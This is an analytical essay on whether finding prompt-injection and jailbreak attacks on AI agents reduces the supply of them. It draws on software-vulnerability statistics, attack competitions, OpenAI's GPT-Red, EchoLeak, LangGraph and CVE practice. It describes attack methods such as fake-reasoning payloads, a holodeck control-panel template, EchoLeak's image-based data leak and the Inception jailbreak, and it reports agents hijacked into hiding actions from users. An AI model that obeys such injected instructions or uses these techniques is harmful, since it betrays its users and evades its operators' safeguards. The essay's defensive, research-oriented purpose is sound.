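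Nasr and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that cryptographers also assume a powerful attacker, but good encryption survives because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform. A defence that attackers can break in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors lacks that protection, so its makers shouldn't call it robust. That is a fair standard for using the word "robust", but a day's delay may still have value, and the team also says that filters can usefully block unsophisticated attacks.

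Real attackers face limits. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns copying a model by collecting its answers, lists money, usage quotas, rate limits and monitoring among them. These limits also apply to injection attacks. If an attacker needs 247 tries and a defender has a 1% chance of noticing each one, the defender will notice at least one about 92% of the time.

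But an attacker who makes all 247 tries on their own mailbox risks detection only by the provider's monitoring, and can then send the finished payload to 10,000 people. If it still works on other mailboxes, the search took about one try for every 40 targets. The relevant comparison is between the effort of finding a payload and everything the attacker can gain from it before someone blocks it. That effort may also fall over time, since Kurakin and colleagues found that better attacking models broke the same targets more often. Any measurement of the effort needed to break a defence should therefore include the date and a description of the attacker.

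The objection also overstates how uniformly defences fail. In the 500-round campaigns, every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, but an output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks that tried to extract hidden information through the model's replies. Preventing such leaks is a narrower problem than stopping an agent from misusing its tools, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the email assistant. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

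Training may also work better when the attacks keep changing. *CoER* (2026) trained a small Qwen model against an attacking model that was learning at the same time, much as GPT-Red does with larger models. The most successful of the saved attackers broke the trained defender in seven of 1,187 test cases (0.59%). Outsiders with a different method and a comparable budget would provide a better test, because these attackers came from the same project as the defence, and the image classifiers' protection did not extend beyond the attacks used in training.

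## Does finding attacks leave fewer to find?

Attackers who adapt and have enough attempts get past most defences that depend on a model's judgement. Finding their attacks would still be useful if each repair made the next attack harder to find. But if the supply of attacks is endless, as Bargury argues, repairs hardly reduce it. Security researchers debated the same question about ordinary software long before AI agents existed, and some collected data to settle it.

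### Sparse or dense?

In May 2014, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked in The Atlantic whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Dan Geer, a US computer security researcher, took up the question that August in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a speech to the Black Hat security conference (Geer, 2014). He compared a program with six flaws to one with 6,000. Fixing one flaw removes about a sixth of an attacker's options in the first program but makes no detectable difference in the second. Geer believed that flaws were sparse enough for the US government to buy every one on the market, at ten times any rival bid, and publish them all, which would make other countries' secret stockpiles worthless. The plan would fail if flaws were dense, and Geer had no measurement showing that they were sparse.

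In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla tested whether researchers were using up a limited stock of flaws. If they were, Rescorla reasoned, any one version of a program should yield fewer flaws as it aged. ICAT, an index of flaws run by NIST, listed 111 for Windows NT 4.0, 106 for Solaris 2.5.1, 51 for Red Hat Linux 7.0 and 39 for FreeBSD 4.0. Rescorla counted them by quarter after each program's release and found no statistically significant decline in any of the four. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Even when Rescorla pooled all the data in a way that exaggerated any decline, the stock took about two and a half years to halve.

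Rescorla then worked out when it pays to disclose a flaw. Publishing it along with a fix leads to attacks on everyone who is slow to install the fix. Call the damage from those attacks P. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless a criminal finds the same flaw, in which case there is a period of secret attacks, with damage S, before the public ones begin. If p is the chance of such a rediscovery, disclosure reduces the expected damage only when:

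p × (S + P) > P

If secret attacks would do a tenth as much damage as public ones, publishing a flaw reduces the expected damage only when p, the chance that a criminal would otherwise find it, is above 91%. When there are many flaws and their number is barely falling, p is far lower. Rescorla concluded that the evidence didn't justify the effort put into finding and publishing flaws.

The conclusion has limits that matter for agents. It covers new examples of known kinds of flaw, and Rescorla exempted research into new kinds and into automatic methods of discovery. Rescorla also conceded that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it. That was difficult for software that customers install, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. It is much easier for the email assistant's operator, who runs the model and filters on its own servers. One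 update protects every user at once, so P could be close to zero.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter distrusted the ICAT data because the index often failed to record that a flaw also affected older versions of a program, which made flaws look newer than they were. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), they instead traced 140 flaws in the operating system OpenBSD through seven and a half years of changes to its source code. The first version they studied already contained 87 of the flaws. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using the statistical model that best fitted the data, they estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found by the end of the period.

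OpenBSD's stock of flaws was therefore shrinking, but slowly, since half of the original flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so waning interest might explain part of the decline. They also deliberately chose a system whose developers were unusually careful about security. OpenBSD changes slowly too. At least 61% of the code in the last version they studied was unchanged since the first, so repairs to that code lasted. Language model developers, by contrast, replace their models every few months, and a weakness they have trained out of one model could return in the next.

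Researchers can also estimate how many flaws exist from how often two parties find the same one. Frequent overlap suggests a small stock, because two people searching a large one would rarely find the same flaw. In 2017, researchers at RAND, a US research institute, obtained a private collection of more than 200 zero-days, which are flaws that the vendor doesn't know about. According to Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero-Day Software Vulnerabilities Have A Lifespan of Almost Seven Years*, the public learned of a zero-day an average of 6.9 years after its private discovery. RAND estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year.

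In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) estimated a higher rate from records of more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome and Android, with two or more parties independently finding 15 to 20% of flaws within a year. The difference is probably due in large part to the samples, because RAND's collection consisted of flaws that had stayed secret, which tend to be hard to find. Neither figure fits Rescorla's extreme case, in which the stock of flaws is practically infinite and rediscovery almost never happens.

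Thor Lancelot Simon raised this objection on a mailing list when Rescorla's paper appeared, saying that, in long experience, the bugs one person finds are very much the bugs that others are likely to find. Rescorla answered that how often this happens was an open question. A reader of Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) later explained why it matters. Fixing flaws helps, even when they are dense, if attackers and defenders look in the same places. If they look in different places, defenders can fix most of a program's flaws without fixing the ones that attackers use.

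### How much does one repair close?

Geer's comparison assumes that each repair removes one flaw. For agents, a repair might stop a single wording of an attack or thousands of related ones, and how many it stops can matter more than how many exist. A simple model illustrates this, but nobody has measured its inputs.

Suppose N different payloads would hijack the email assistant. Researchers find d of them, and the repair that follows each discovery blocks g payloads, chosen at random from the whole N. Any particular payload survives one repair with probability 1 − g/N, and it survives all d repairs with that probability multiplied by itself d times. The expected share of payloads that the repairs close is therefore:

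1 − (1 − g/N)ᵈ

The table uses N = 1,000,000 and d = 1,000. The last column assumes that an attacker tries payloads at random, so the search time is inversely proportional to the number of working payloads left.

| Payloads blocked by each repair (g) | Share closed after 1,000 repairs | Attacker's search takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.001 times as long |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.1 times as long |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.7 times as long |
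| 10,000 | 99.996% | about 23,000 times as long |

The researchers found the same number of attacks in every row. A filter that looks for the exact hidden sentence in the false invoice belongs in the first row, and 1,000 such filters would achieve almost nothing. The web shop's parameterised query would go below the last row, because it blocked all N attacks at once. The third row shows why the share of attacks closed is a poor measure of a repair. With 63% of attacks closed, an attacker would still find a working payload after 2.7 times as many tries, and one is enough.

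The model leaves out that real repairs tend to block payloads that resemble one another. If attackers favour those kinds of payload, repairs will help more than the table suggests, as the reader of Schneier's post pointed out, and if attackers favour other kinds, repairs will help less. The model also leaves out that a new AI model can bring new weaknesses, which raises N. Still, the table suggests looking for evidence of how widely each repair generalises, because a large number of successful attacks doesn't make research futile if repairs generalise widely enough.

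### Two competitions

Gray Swan has run the largest public tests of how many attacks there are. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, using direct and indirect prompt injections in 44 scenarios against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29, and participants found successful attacks on every model for every kind of misbehaviour they were asked to cause.

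The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them. A single attempt worked on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts raised the share to close to 100% for most models. The replay included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not taken part in the contest, and both were vulnerable to attacks developed on other models. An attacker could therefore start with existing attacks when targeting a newly released model.

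The second competition, which Gray Swan held in late 2025 and CAISI helped to analyse, covered only indirect injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

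Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of successful attacks against the number of attempts on each model. The curves rose in nearly straight lines, even for the most robust models. They would have levelled off if participants had been using up a small stock of attacks. For a few models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the line became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had discovered a good strategy and were reusing it.

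The straight lines are weaker evidence for an endless supply of attacks than they appear, because the developers apparently kept the same version of each model throughout and fixed nothing while the count rose. A weakness that nobody fixes can be exploited repeatedly. The lines show that attacks don't run out under those conditions, but not whether they would if developers fixed the weaknesses.

The count also includes near-copies as separate successes. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates for each model and scenario, but a participant could still add to the total by changing one word of a successful payload and resending it. A straight line could therefore come from many different attacks or from small variations on a few. Ecologists handle a similar problem by counting new species instead of new animals. If the last hundred hours of a survey turn up thousands of beetles but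 no new species, the list is probably nearly complete. A comparable curve for injections would show the number of new kinds of attack.

### A few tricks, many wordings

Data from the second competition partly show how varied the attacks were. Dziemian and colleagues took a set of successful attacks and used software to group those with nearly the same text. The largest group that worked in several scenarios contained 63 attacks, all written by one participant from one template. The participant told the agent that it was inside a simulation, like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, and presented a fake control panel whose settings the agent was supposed to obey. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who taught a model to distrust the template would block all 63 attacks.

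That is encouraging for repair, but the five groups that worked in at least three scenarios together contained only 117 of the 2,679 attacks in the organisers' benchmark. Fixing all five templates would have left the great majority of the attacks working.

Broader strategies recur far more often than particular texts. In fake reasoning, for example, the payload imitates the notes a model writes to itself before acting, so that the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. The notes might say that the model has already checked a command and found it safe. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists fake reasoning among the common strategies of the first competition. In the second, it succeeded in 4.3% of the attempts that used it, the highest rate of any strategy. An attacking model trained by OpenAI also came up with it, as did an academic team at about the same time.

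These discoveries weren't all independent, since people who enter such competitions read about earlier competitions. But a limited stock of strategies would lead to repeated discoveries, even if each strategy could be worded in a practically unlimited number of ways. Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies, but that isn't a count of how many exist, because they deliberately condensed nearly 1,000 groups into a short list.

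Attacks on the most robust models may be the most useful ones to find. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the Opus attacks exploit something basic about how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks work on weaker models. If so, a fix for one of the 44 could block many more attacks than a fix for one of the Qwen attacks. The competition didn't test this, and an attacker who obtains one of the 44 can also use it against more models.

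### An attacker that trains the defender

Testing whether repairs generalise requires somebody to find attacks, train a model on them and then try attacks that weren't part of the training. OpenAI did this on a very large scale with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the method, called self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders learn from the same contests. In a typical round:

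1. The training software picks a defender and an ordinary task, such as finding a document. It also picks a piece of text that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as stealing a password.
2. GPT-Red writes a payload, tries it on the defender, sees what the defender does and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
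3. Automatic checks reject payloads that a real attacker could not have planted. An invalid payload earns nothing.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
5. Training adjusts both models so that they are more likely to repeat what earned a reward.

The attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks when trained against only one defender, but with many defenders it learned to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its main GPT-5 models.

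A smaller experiment shows how the attacks changed as the attacker and defender adapted to each other. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist, and the attacker then switched to another strategy. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early, while fake reasoning emerged only later. This gives some support to both sides of the dispute over whether vulnerability research is futile. The defender's repairs held well enough to force the attacker to change strategy, which blocking single wordings would not have done. But the attacker kept finding other strategies, and its later versions were better than its earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender.

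The same experiment compared three ways of producing attacks for training. The first used a fixed attacker, the second used a fixed attacker that could try its payloads on the defender first, and the third used an attacker that learned. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on tests not used in training. This is better evidence than comparing successive products, which differ in many ways besides the attacks used to train them. It suggests that new attacks make a defender stronger, provided the search for them continues as the defender improves.

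OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The table gives the results for several kinds of attack.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 99.95% |
| Fake reasoning, in direct injections | 95.9% |
| GPT-Red's attempts in the scenarios of Gray Swan's second competition | more than 96% |
| Strong attacks and whole types of task kept out of the training | just over 50% to 89% |
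| Attacks written by people in Gray Swan's second competition | 100% |

The first figure comes from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), and the others from Wallace and colleagues. The result for fake reasoning is the clearest sign of a repair that generalises. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI trained without help from GPT-Red or its predecessors, had resisted such attacks only 5.2% of the time. An improvement that large across newly generated attacks means that the training taught the model to resist most attacks of this kind, whereas a filter might have stopped only a few wordings. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 also remained as capable as before and did not refuse more legitimate requests, so it did not become safer just by doing less.

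The fourth row is the hardest test of generalisation. In one part, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded all tasks in which an agent writes software from the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests without having trained on any of them, but between 11% and almost 50% still succeeded. Scoring errors account for some of these successes, but Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

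GPT-Red also found attacks that the human competitors had missed. In a copy of Gray Swan's second competition, it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people had done so in 13%. After practising only on a simulation, it also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

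The repairs look less effective in an outside test. Gray Swan's collection of attacks, which Anthropic used to compare models, succeeded almost as often on GPT-5.6 Sol as on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had already been trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red, so this comparison covers only the latest round of training, and Gray Swan's settings may have differed from OpenAI's. Even so, that round made GPT-5.6 almost immune to GPT-Red's direct injections but hardly changed its resistance to Gray Swan's collection. In the illustration's terms, g seems to be large for attacks that resemble those used in training and much smaller for others.

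### From ten minutes to seven hours

The endless-supply claim is about the effort needed to find new attacks, but all these figures are success rates. Few researchers record how long each new attack takes to find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has recorded this for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer most or all of the requests a safeguard is meant to block, so it is much harder to find than a trick that works on one request.

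In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, about 42 times as long. In the illustration, slowing an attacker down that much would take about 3,700 repairs if each blocked 1,000 payloads out of a million, or about 3.7 million repairs if each blocked only one.

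The comparison covers only two models and one subject, which developers protect more heavily than almost any other. They use filters that detect a narrow range of dangerous knowledge. Developers can't define such a narrow range for an email agent, because forwarding a message is sometimes what the user wants. The Institute's figures therefore don't show that injections have become 42 times harder to find. But they show that the effort needed to break a safeguard can rise steeply from one model to the next, which couldn't happen if the supply of easy attacks were endless.

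The Institute nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Seven hours is less than a day, so Bargury's remark about same-day replacements would have held even for the second model. But while many people can spend ten minutes looking for a replacement, far fewer have the skill to find one that takes an expert seven hours.

Such a gain also depends on attackers' tools not improving. Kurakin and colleagues found that more capable attacking models broke the same targets more often, and GPT-Red did better than hundreds of people. An automated attacker that worked 42 times as fast as the Institute's experts would cut the search on the second model back to ten minutes.

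## Which flaws can be fixed and given a CVE number?

Faster attackers matter less if a hijacked agent can't do harm. The adaptive tests and competitions support the no-fix claim that no patch stops a language model from following a stranger's instructions. But the user in the email case wants the login code to stay in the mailbox, and whether it does depends on more than the model.

### One injection, three bugs

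Joseph Thacker, who hunts for flaws in AI products for bounties, used to treat prompt injection as a vulnerability in its own right. In November 2025, Thacker argued that injection is usually just a way to deliver an attack. Thacker's impression is that in about 95% of cases, the real bug is what the application lets the model's output do. Thacker's examples all involve an application that lets users chat with their email. In each, a stranger's message tells the AI to summarise the mail, include a login code and get the summary to the attacker.

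Many chat applications display any image the model's answer links to, so the attacker can ask for an image whose web address contains the summary. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends that address, including the code, to the attacker's server. The developer can fix this by asking the user before loading anything from outside, or by allowing images only from a short list of trusted sites.

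If the assistant can send email, it can mail the summary to the attacker, as it did with the false invoice. Thacker's fix is to make the user approve every outgoing message. This is probably the weakest of the fixes, because a user who approves 30 harmless messages a day may not read the next one.

If the assistant can open web pages, it can leak the summary in the address of a page it visits. The safest fix is to remove web access, and the next best is to ask the user before each request. Some developers let the model open only addresses the user has supplied, so it can't make up one that contains stolen text.

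None of these repairs requires the model to recognise an attack. Thacker also recommends telling the model to ignore instructions in outside text, but expects attackers to get past such rules. Bargury's exception for architecture covers the same kind of mistake. Thacker wants researchers to name the actual bug in a report, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent", because one injection can expose several bugs that need different repairs.

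The remaining 5% are mostly agents that are used to make judgements. For example, a company might use an agent to read its security logs and raise alerts. An attacker who can get text into the logs could tell the agent to ignore a break-in. No permission setting prevents this, because the agent has to be able to ignore harmless events. Having a person check every decision would defeat the agent's purpose. Thacker accepts that prompt injection is itself the vulnerability in these cases, and can suggest only better prompts, filters and training.

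This exception may cover more than 5% of cases. An email summary also depends on the model's judgement about what matters. The marketing email that hid an urgent deadline in Gray Swan's second competition would have got past all three of Thacker's fixes.

### Miessler's reply

Miessler, a friend of Thacker's, answered that prompt injection is a vulnerability even if nobody can remove it. He gives the example of the Pope, whose job requires him to walk among crowds, within reach of thousands of strangers. That exposure is still a vulnerability, and calling it one encourages people to look for alternatives, such as a body double. Miessler hopes that treating a model's confusion of instructions and data as a vulnerability will likewise lead to new designs, such as signed instructions. He also points out that everyone calls SQL injection a vulnerability, although it arises from the same confusion.

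The SQL comparison partly supports Thacker, though. Developers fix SQL injection in the web shop's software, not in the database. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the same case for language models. The comparison fails in one respect, because agents have no equivalent of the parameterised query.

Thacker and Miessler disagree less about repairs than the titles of their pieces suggest. Miessler concedes that a bounty programme needs evidence of a specific attack and its impact, because it aims to fix specific problems. But a company's security team has to consider total risk, including risk it can't remove.

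Whether a flaw can be fixed depends largely on what developers would have to change: the ordinary code around the model, the design of the agent's permissions and data flows, or the model's behaviour.

### Ordinary code: LangGraph

LangGraph is an open-source framework for building agents, with more than 50 million downloads a month. It can save an agent's state at each step so the agent can remember earlier work. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Check Point found a way to take over a server through these saved states.

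The attack combined two flaws. The first, CVE-2025-67644, could be exploited in applications that let users search the saved states with a filter. When LangGraph kept the states in an SQLite database, it pasted part of the filter into an SQL command, much as the careless web shop did. An attacker could therefore add an invented row to the search results without writing to the database. LangGraph then unpacked the row as if it were a real saved state. The second flaw, CVE-2026-28277, was that the unpacking code would run any Python function named in the data. By naming the function that runs operating-system commands, the attacker could run any command on the server.

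The attack did not depend on chance or on a model misreading anything, but it did require the application to use SQLite and let users control the filter. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, runs a hosted service that was not vulnerable because it uses a different database. Check Point reported the flaws on 19 November 2025. Three weeks later, LangChain released a fix for the SQL flaw, which was enough to stop the attack, and it fixed the unpacking code in March 2026. Other researchers independently found both flaws at around the same time, which is weak evidence that the number of such flaws is limited.

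*The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026) reports that Check Point discussed eleven flaws in six agent frameworks at a conference that August, and that most were of kinds security teams have known for decades. One of them, in Microsoft's Agent Framework, involved injection. One user's injected text could place a payload in the saved state, and the payload could run on the server when another user rewound the session. If the code that unpacks the saved state never ran functions named in the data, this attack would fail however the attacker worded the injection.

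### Permissions and data flows: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that a single email from a stranger could make it leak them. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack in four steps:

1. Microsoft used a classifier to detect injections in incoming text. The attacker worded the email as an ordinary request to its human recipient, and the classifier missed it. The email also asked that nobody mention it, so Copilot's answer did not reveal where the instruction came from.
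2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers. It missed links in a less common format that puts the web address on a separate line.
3. The user would still have had to click on the link. The attacker asked for an image instead, because the application loads images automatically.
4. The application loaded images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address on request, so the attacker routed the image through it.

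When an employee later asked Copilot about a project, the answer would contain what looked like a broken image. Loading the image would send confidential text, included in its address, to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything.

EchoLeak is Thacker's image bug in a real product. Microsoft already had the list of trusted sites that Thacker recommends, but one of them passed requests on to untrusted sites. A developer can find this flaw in ordinary code by checking what each trusted site does, but nobody can check every wording that might make a model comply.

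Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. It said customers didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence of real attacks. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft had a hotfix ready by April but delayed it after finding more flaws in May. Microsoft's early attempts to block the attack's pathways in each application had failed, partly because the AI behaved unpredictably.

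Reddy and Gujral describe two changes. Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common kind of link from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Using those options makes Copilot less useful, because it may then ignore relevant information.

Neither change teaches the model to distinguish a stranger's instructions from the user's. Stripping one kind of link differs from blocking one wording because only a limited number of formats make an application load an image, and its developer can list them. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, 2025) attributes the flaw to the design, which combines private data, strangers' text and a way to send data out, as an email assistant does. Bargury's team reported that other attacks on Copilot still worked in August 2025.

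### The model's behaviour: "Inception"

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, described two jailbreaks in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025). In the first, called "Inception", the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, and then a second scenario inside it where the model has no safety rules. This worked with almost the same wording on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In the second, the user asks how the model should *not* reply to a request, and then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions.

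The developer of such a service has no faulty line of code to correct. Withdrawing a permission wouldn't help either, because the harm is in the text the model writes. According to CERT/CC, various vendors provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. The note includes only one statement, in which DeepSeek calls the finding a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. It lists the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as "unknown". Customers can't tell from the note which services changed or how often the jailbreaks still worked afterwards.

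Franco's later tests suggest that developers can almost eliminate known tricks of this kind and still not stop an attacker who adapts. The claim that there is no fix is therefore well supported for the model's behaviour, but it doesn't apply to LangGraph's code or to the route EchoLeak used to send data out.

### Limits that hold whatever the model does

A developer can also design an agent so that even a completely hijacked model cannot take certain actions. Christodorescu and colleagues use a comparison with computer memory to explain why this limit has to come from outside the model. Computers mark some areas of memory as data, and the hardware always refuses to run code stored there. If it refused only 99% of the time, attackers would exploit the other 1%. A model that has learned never to forward login codes can still fail occasionally, so attackers could exploit it in the same way.

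Christodorescu and colleagues discuss two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent writes a program to carry out the user's task. Ordinary software can then check which steps the program takes and where each piece of data goes.

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to a colleague, Anna. In a strict version of this design, the model writes the program before it sees any email. The program fetches the messages, has a model without tools summarise them, and sends the result to Anna. The false invoice can't add a step, because the program is already written, and it can't change the recipient, because the address came from the user. This holds for every wording of the invoice, on every run and at every temperature, provided the software that runs the program has no bugs.

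The guarantee covers the assistant's actions but not the truth of what it writes. The invoice could still make the assistant omit a deadline from its summary or tell Anna to call a fraudster's phone number, so these designs don't remove Thacker's exception.

They also make agents less flexible. If the user says "do whatever Anna's email asks", the right steps depend on text the model hasn't seen when it writes the program. The agent then has to refuse, ask for approval, or let the email influence the plan, which weakens the guarantee.

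The designs also need tools with clear meanings, such as "send this text to this address", but browser agents often have only clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks can't easily distinguish reading a page from making a payment. A system named ceLLMate instead applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to websites, but it needs the websites' developers to explain what those messages do.

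Somebody also has to choose the right rules for each task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, but the agent's input may already contain a stranger's text. Clearing the input is secure but erases what the agent learned during the first task.

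### When a hijacked model does no damage

Critics of vulnerability research also argue that many reported attacks on agents succeed only in simplified tests and would fail against a real product, which has layers of protection around the model. For example, some projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, use agents to answer bug reports. To steal something through such an agent, an outsider has to be able to start it, put malicious instructions in the part of the bug report that the agent reads, and get the model to follow them. The agent also needs access to something valuable. GitHub's default credential for such automation is short-lived and covers only one project, so stealing it may gain the attacker little.

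This is a fair objection to a report that shows only that a model obeyed a strange instruction. But an attacker can look for a project with weaker protections, and most of these obstacles, such as not letting strangers start the agent, don't vary by chance. EchoLeak also shows that an attacker can study each layer and find a way past it. The email applications that Wu and colleagues hijacked were real products too.

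Simplified tests can also miss attacks. A simulated email assistant that never loads images would appear safe from EchoLeak. A convincing report therefore states who can trigger the agent, what it reads, what it can access, and what the attacker obtained. It also describes the attempts that failed and what stopped them, so developers learn which of their defences work.

### Filling in a CVE record

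The table compares how the three cases fit the main fields of a CVE record. The EchoLeak entries come from GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of EchoLeak's CVE record with added data. CERT/CC's note on Inception lists no CVE number, so the last column shows the information a record could use.

| Field | LangGraph's SQLite flaw | EchoLeak | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Eight services from different companies |
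| Affected versions | Before 3.0.1 | "-" | Not stated |
| Weakness type | SQL injection | Injection in general | No obvious type |
| Fix | Version 3.0.1 | Changes on Microsoft's servers | Unspecified changes to some services |

The product field works for applications but is awkward for a weakness that many models share. Under the CVE Program's rules, products should get separate numbers unless they share the same vulnerable code. Inception might therefore need eight numbers for what looks like one weakness. NVIDIA argues that giving a model a CVE number would usually be pointless, because the number would only restate that models in general are open to a class of attack. Its one exception is a model that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, because users can identify and remove the poisoned file.

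NVIDIA's argument is weaker where models differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. GPT-5.6 resisted fake reasoning far more often than GPT-5.1, and knowing this would help a customer decide whether to switch. But a CVE record lists a version only as affected or unaffected, so it can't show that GPT-5.6 is less vulnerable than GPT-5.1 but not immune.

The version field can work even for prompt injection when customers install the software. CWE lists a flaw in GitLab, a program for managing software projects, that let an attacker read a private discussion through prompt injection. Its record, CVE-2024-3303, gives exact ranges of affected versions, the last of which ends at 17.8.2, so an administrator can check whether the installed version falls within them.

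Users of a hosted service can't use a version number to tell whether a flaw affects them. Microsoft put a dash in the version field of EchoLeak's CVE record and tagged the flaw as belonging to an exclusively hosted service. The record gives the publication date but not the repair date, so a company can't tell which weeks of its logs to check. Developers can also update a hosted model without changing its name. If an update made the false-invoice attack work again, the customer would see no new version number, and an old record that marked the flaw as fixed would be misleading. Dates or fixed model snapshots would be more useful than a dash, provided the developer published every change.

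The weakness field refers to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of kinds of flaw. CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* covers applications that build prompts in which the model can't separate users' text from the developer's instructions. By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records cited this type. That number undercounts injection flaws, because Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a broader type that covers injection of any kind. According to the entry, indirect prompt injections and jailbreaks may need a different type, so even the most familiar attack on agents has no settled category.

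Some of the 29 are bugs that ordinary code can fix. In Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, an agent was supposed to get a person's consent before running Python code. According to CWE, a crafted prompt could make the agent use a setting that skipped the consent step. Amazon told users to upgrade to version 0.8.5. Thacker's point applies here too, because an approval step protects nobody if the model can turn it off.

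A flaw doesn't need a fix to get a CVE number. The rules tell the organisations that assign numbers to do so whether or not a fix is available, so the no-fix claim wouldn't exclude prompt injection even if it were true of every layer. Two other rules matter more:

- Getting past a detector generally doesn't count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to. Wording an email so that Microsoft's classifier misses it would probably not earn a number without the data leak that follows.
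- Separate numbers are for flaws that developers can fix independently, and in case of doubt, there should be only one. If one change to the send tool stops a thousand versions of the false invoice, they are one vulnerability.

Together, these rules favour reporting the bug that lets data out over reporting each successful wording.

The CVE Program has been slow to issue guidance specific to AI. In December 2024, a board member warned that without clear guidelines, outside organisations might decide which AI flaws get numbers (CVE Board, 2024). By October 2025, the board had a draft playbook from its AI working group that covered prompt injection, among other topics (CVE Board, 2025). The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

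Companies also set their own rules for which flaws get CVE numbers. OpenAI (2025), which assigns the numbers for its own products, excludes jailbreaks and generally doesn't reserve numbers for flaws on its servers. It might therefore fix a flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT without assigning a number, whereas Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak. If a company declines to number a publicly known flaw, the CVE rules require an organisation above it in the programme to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, to have another body assign the number.

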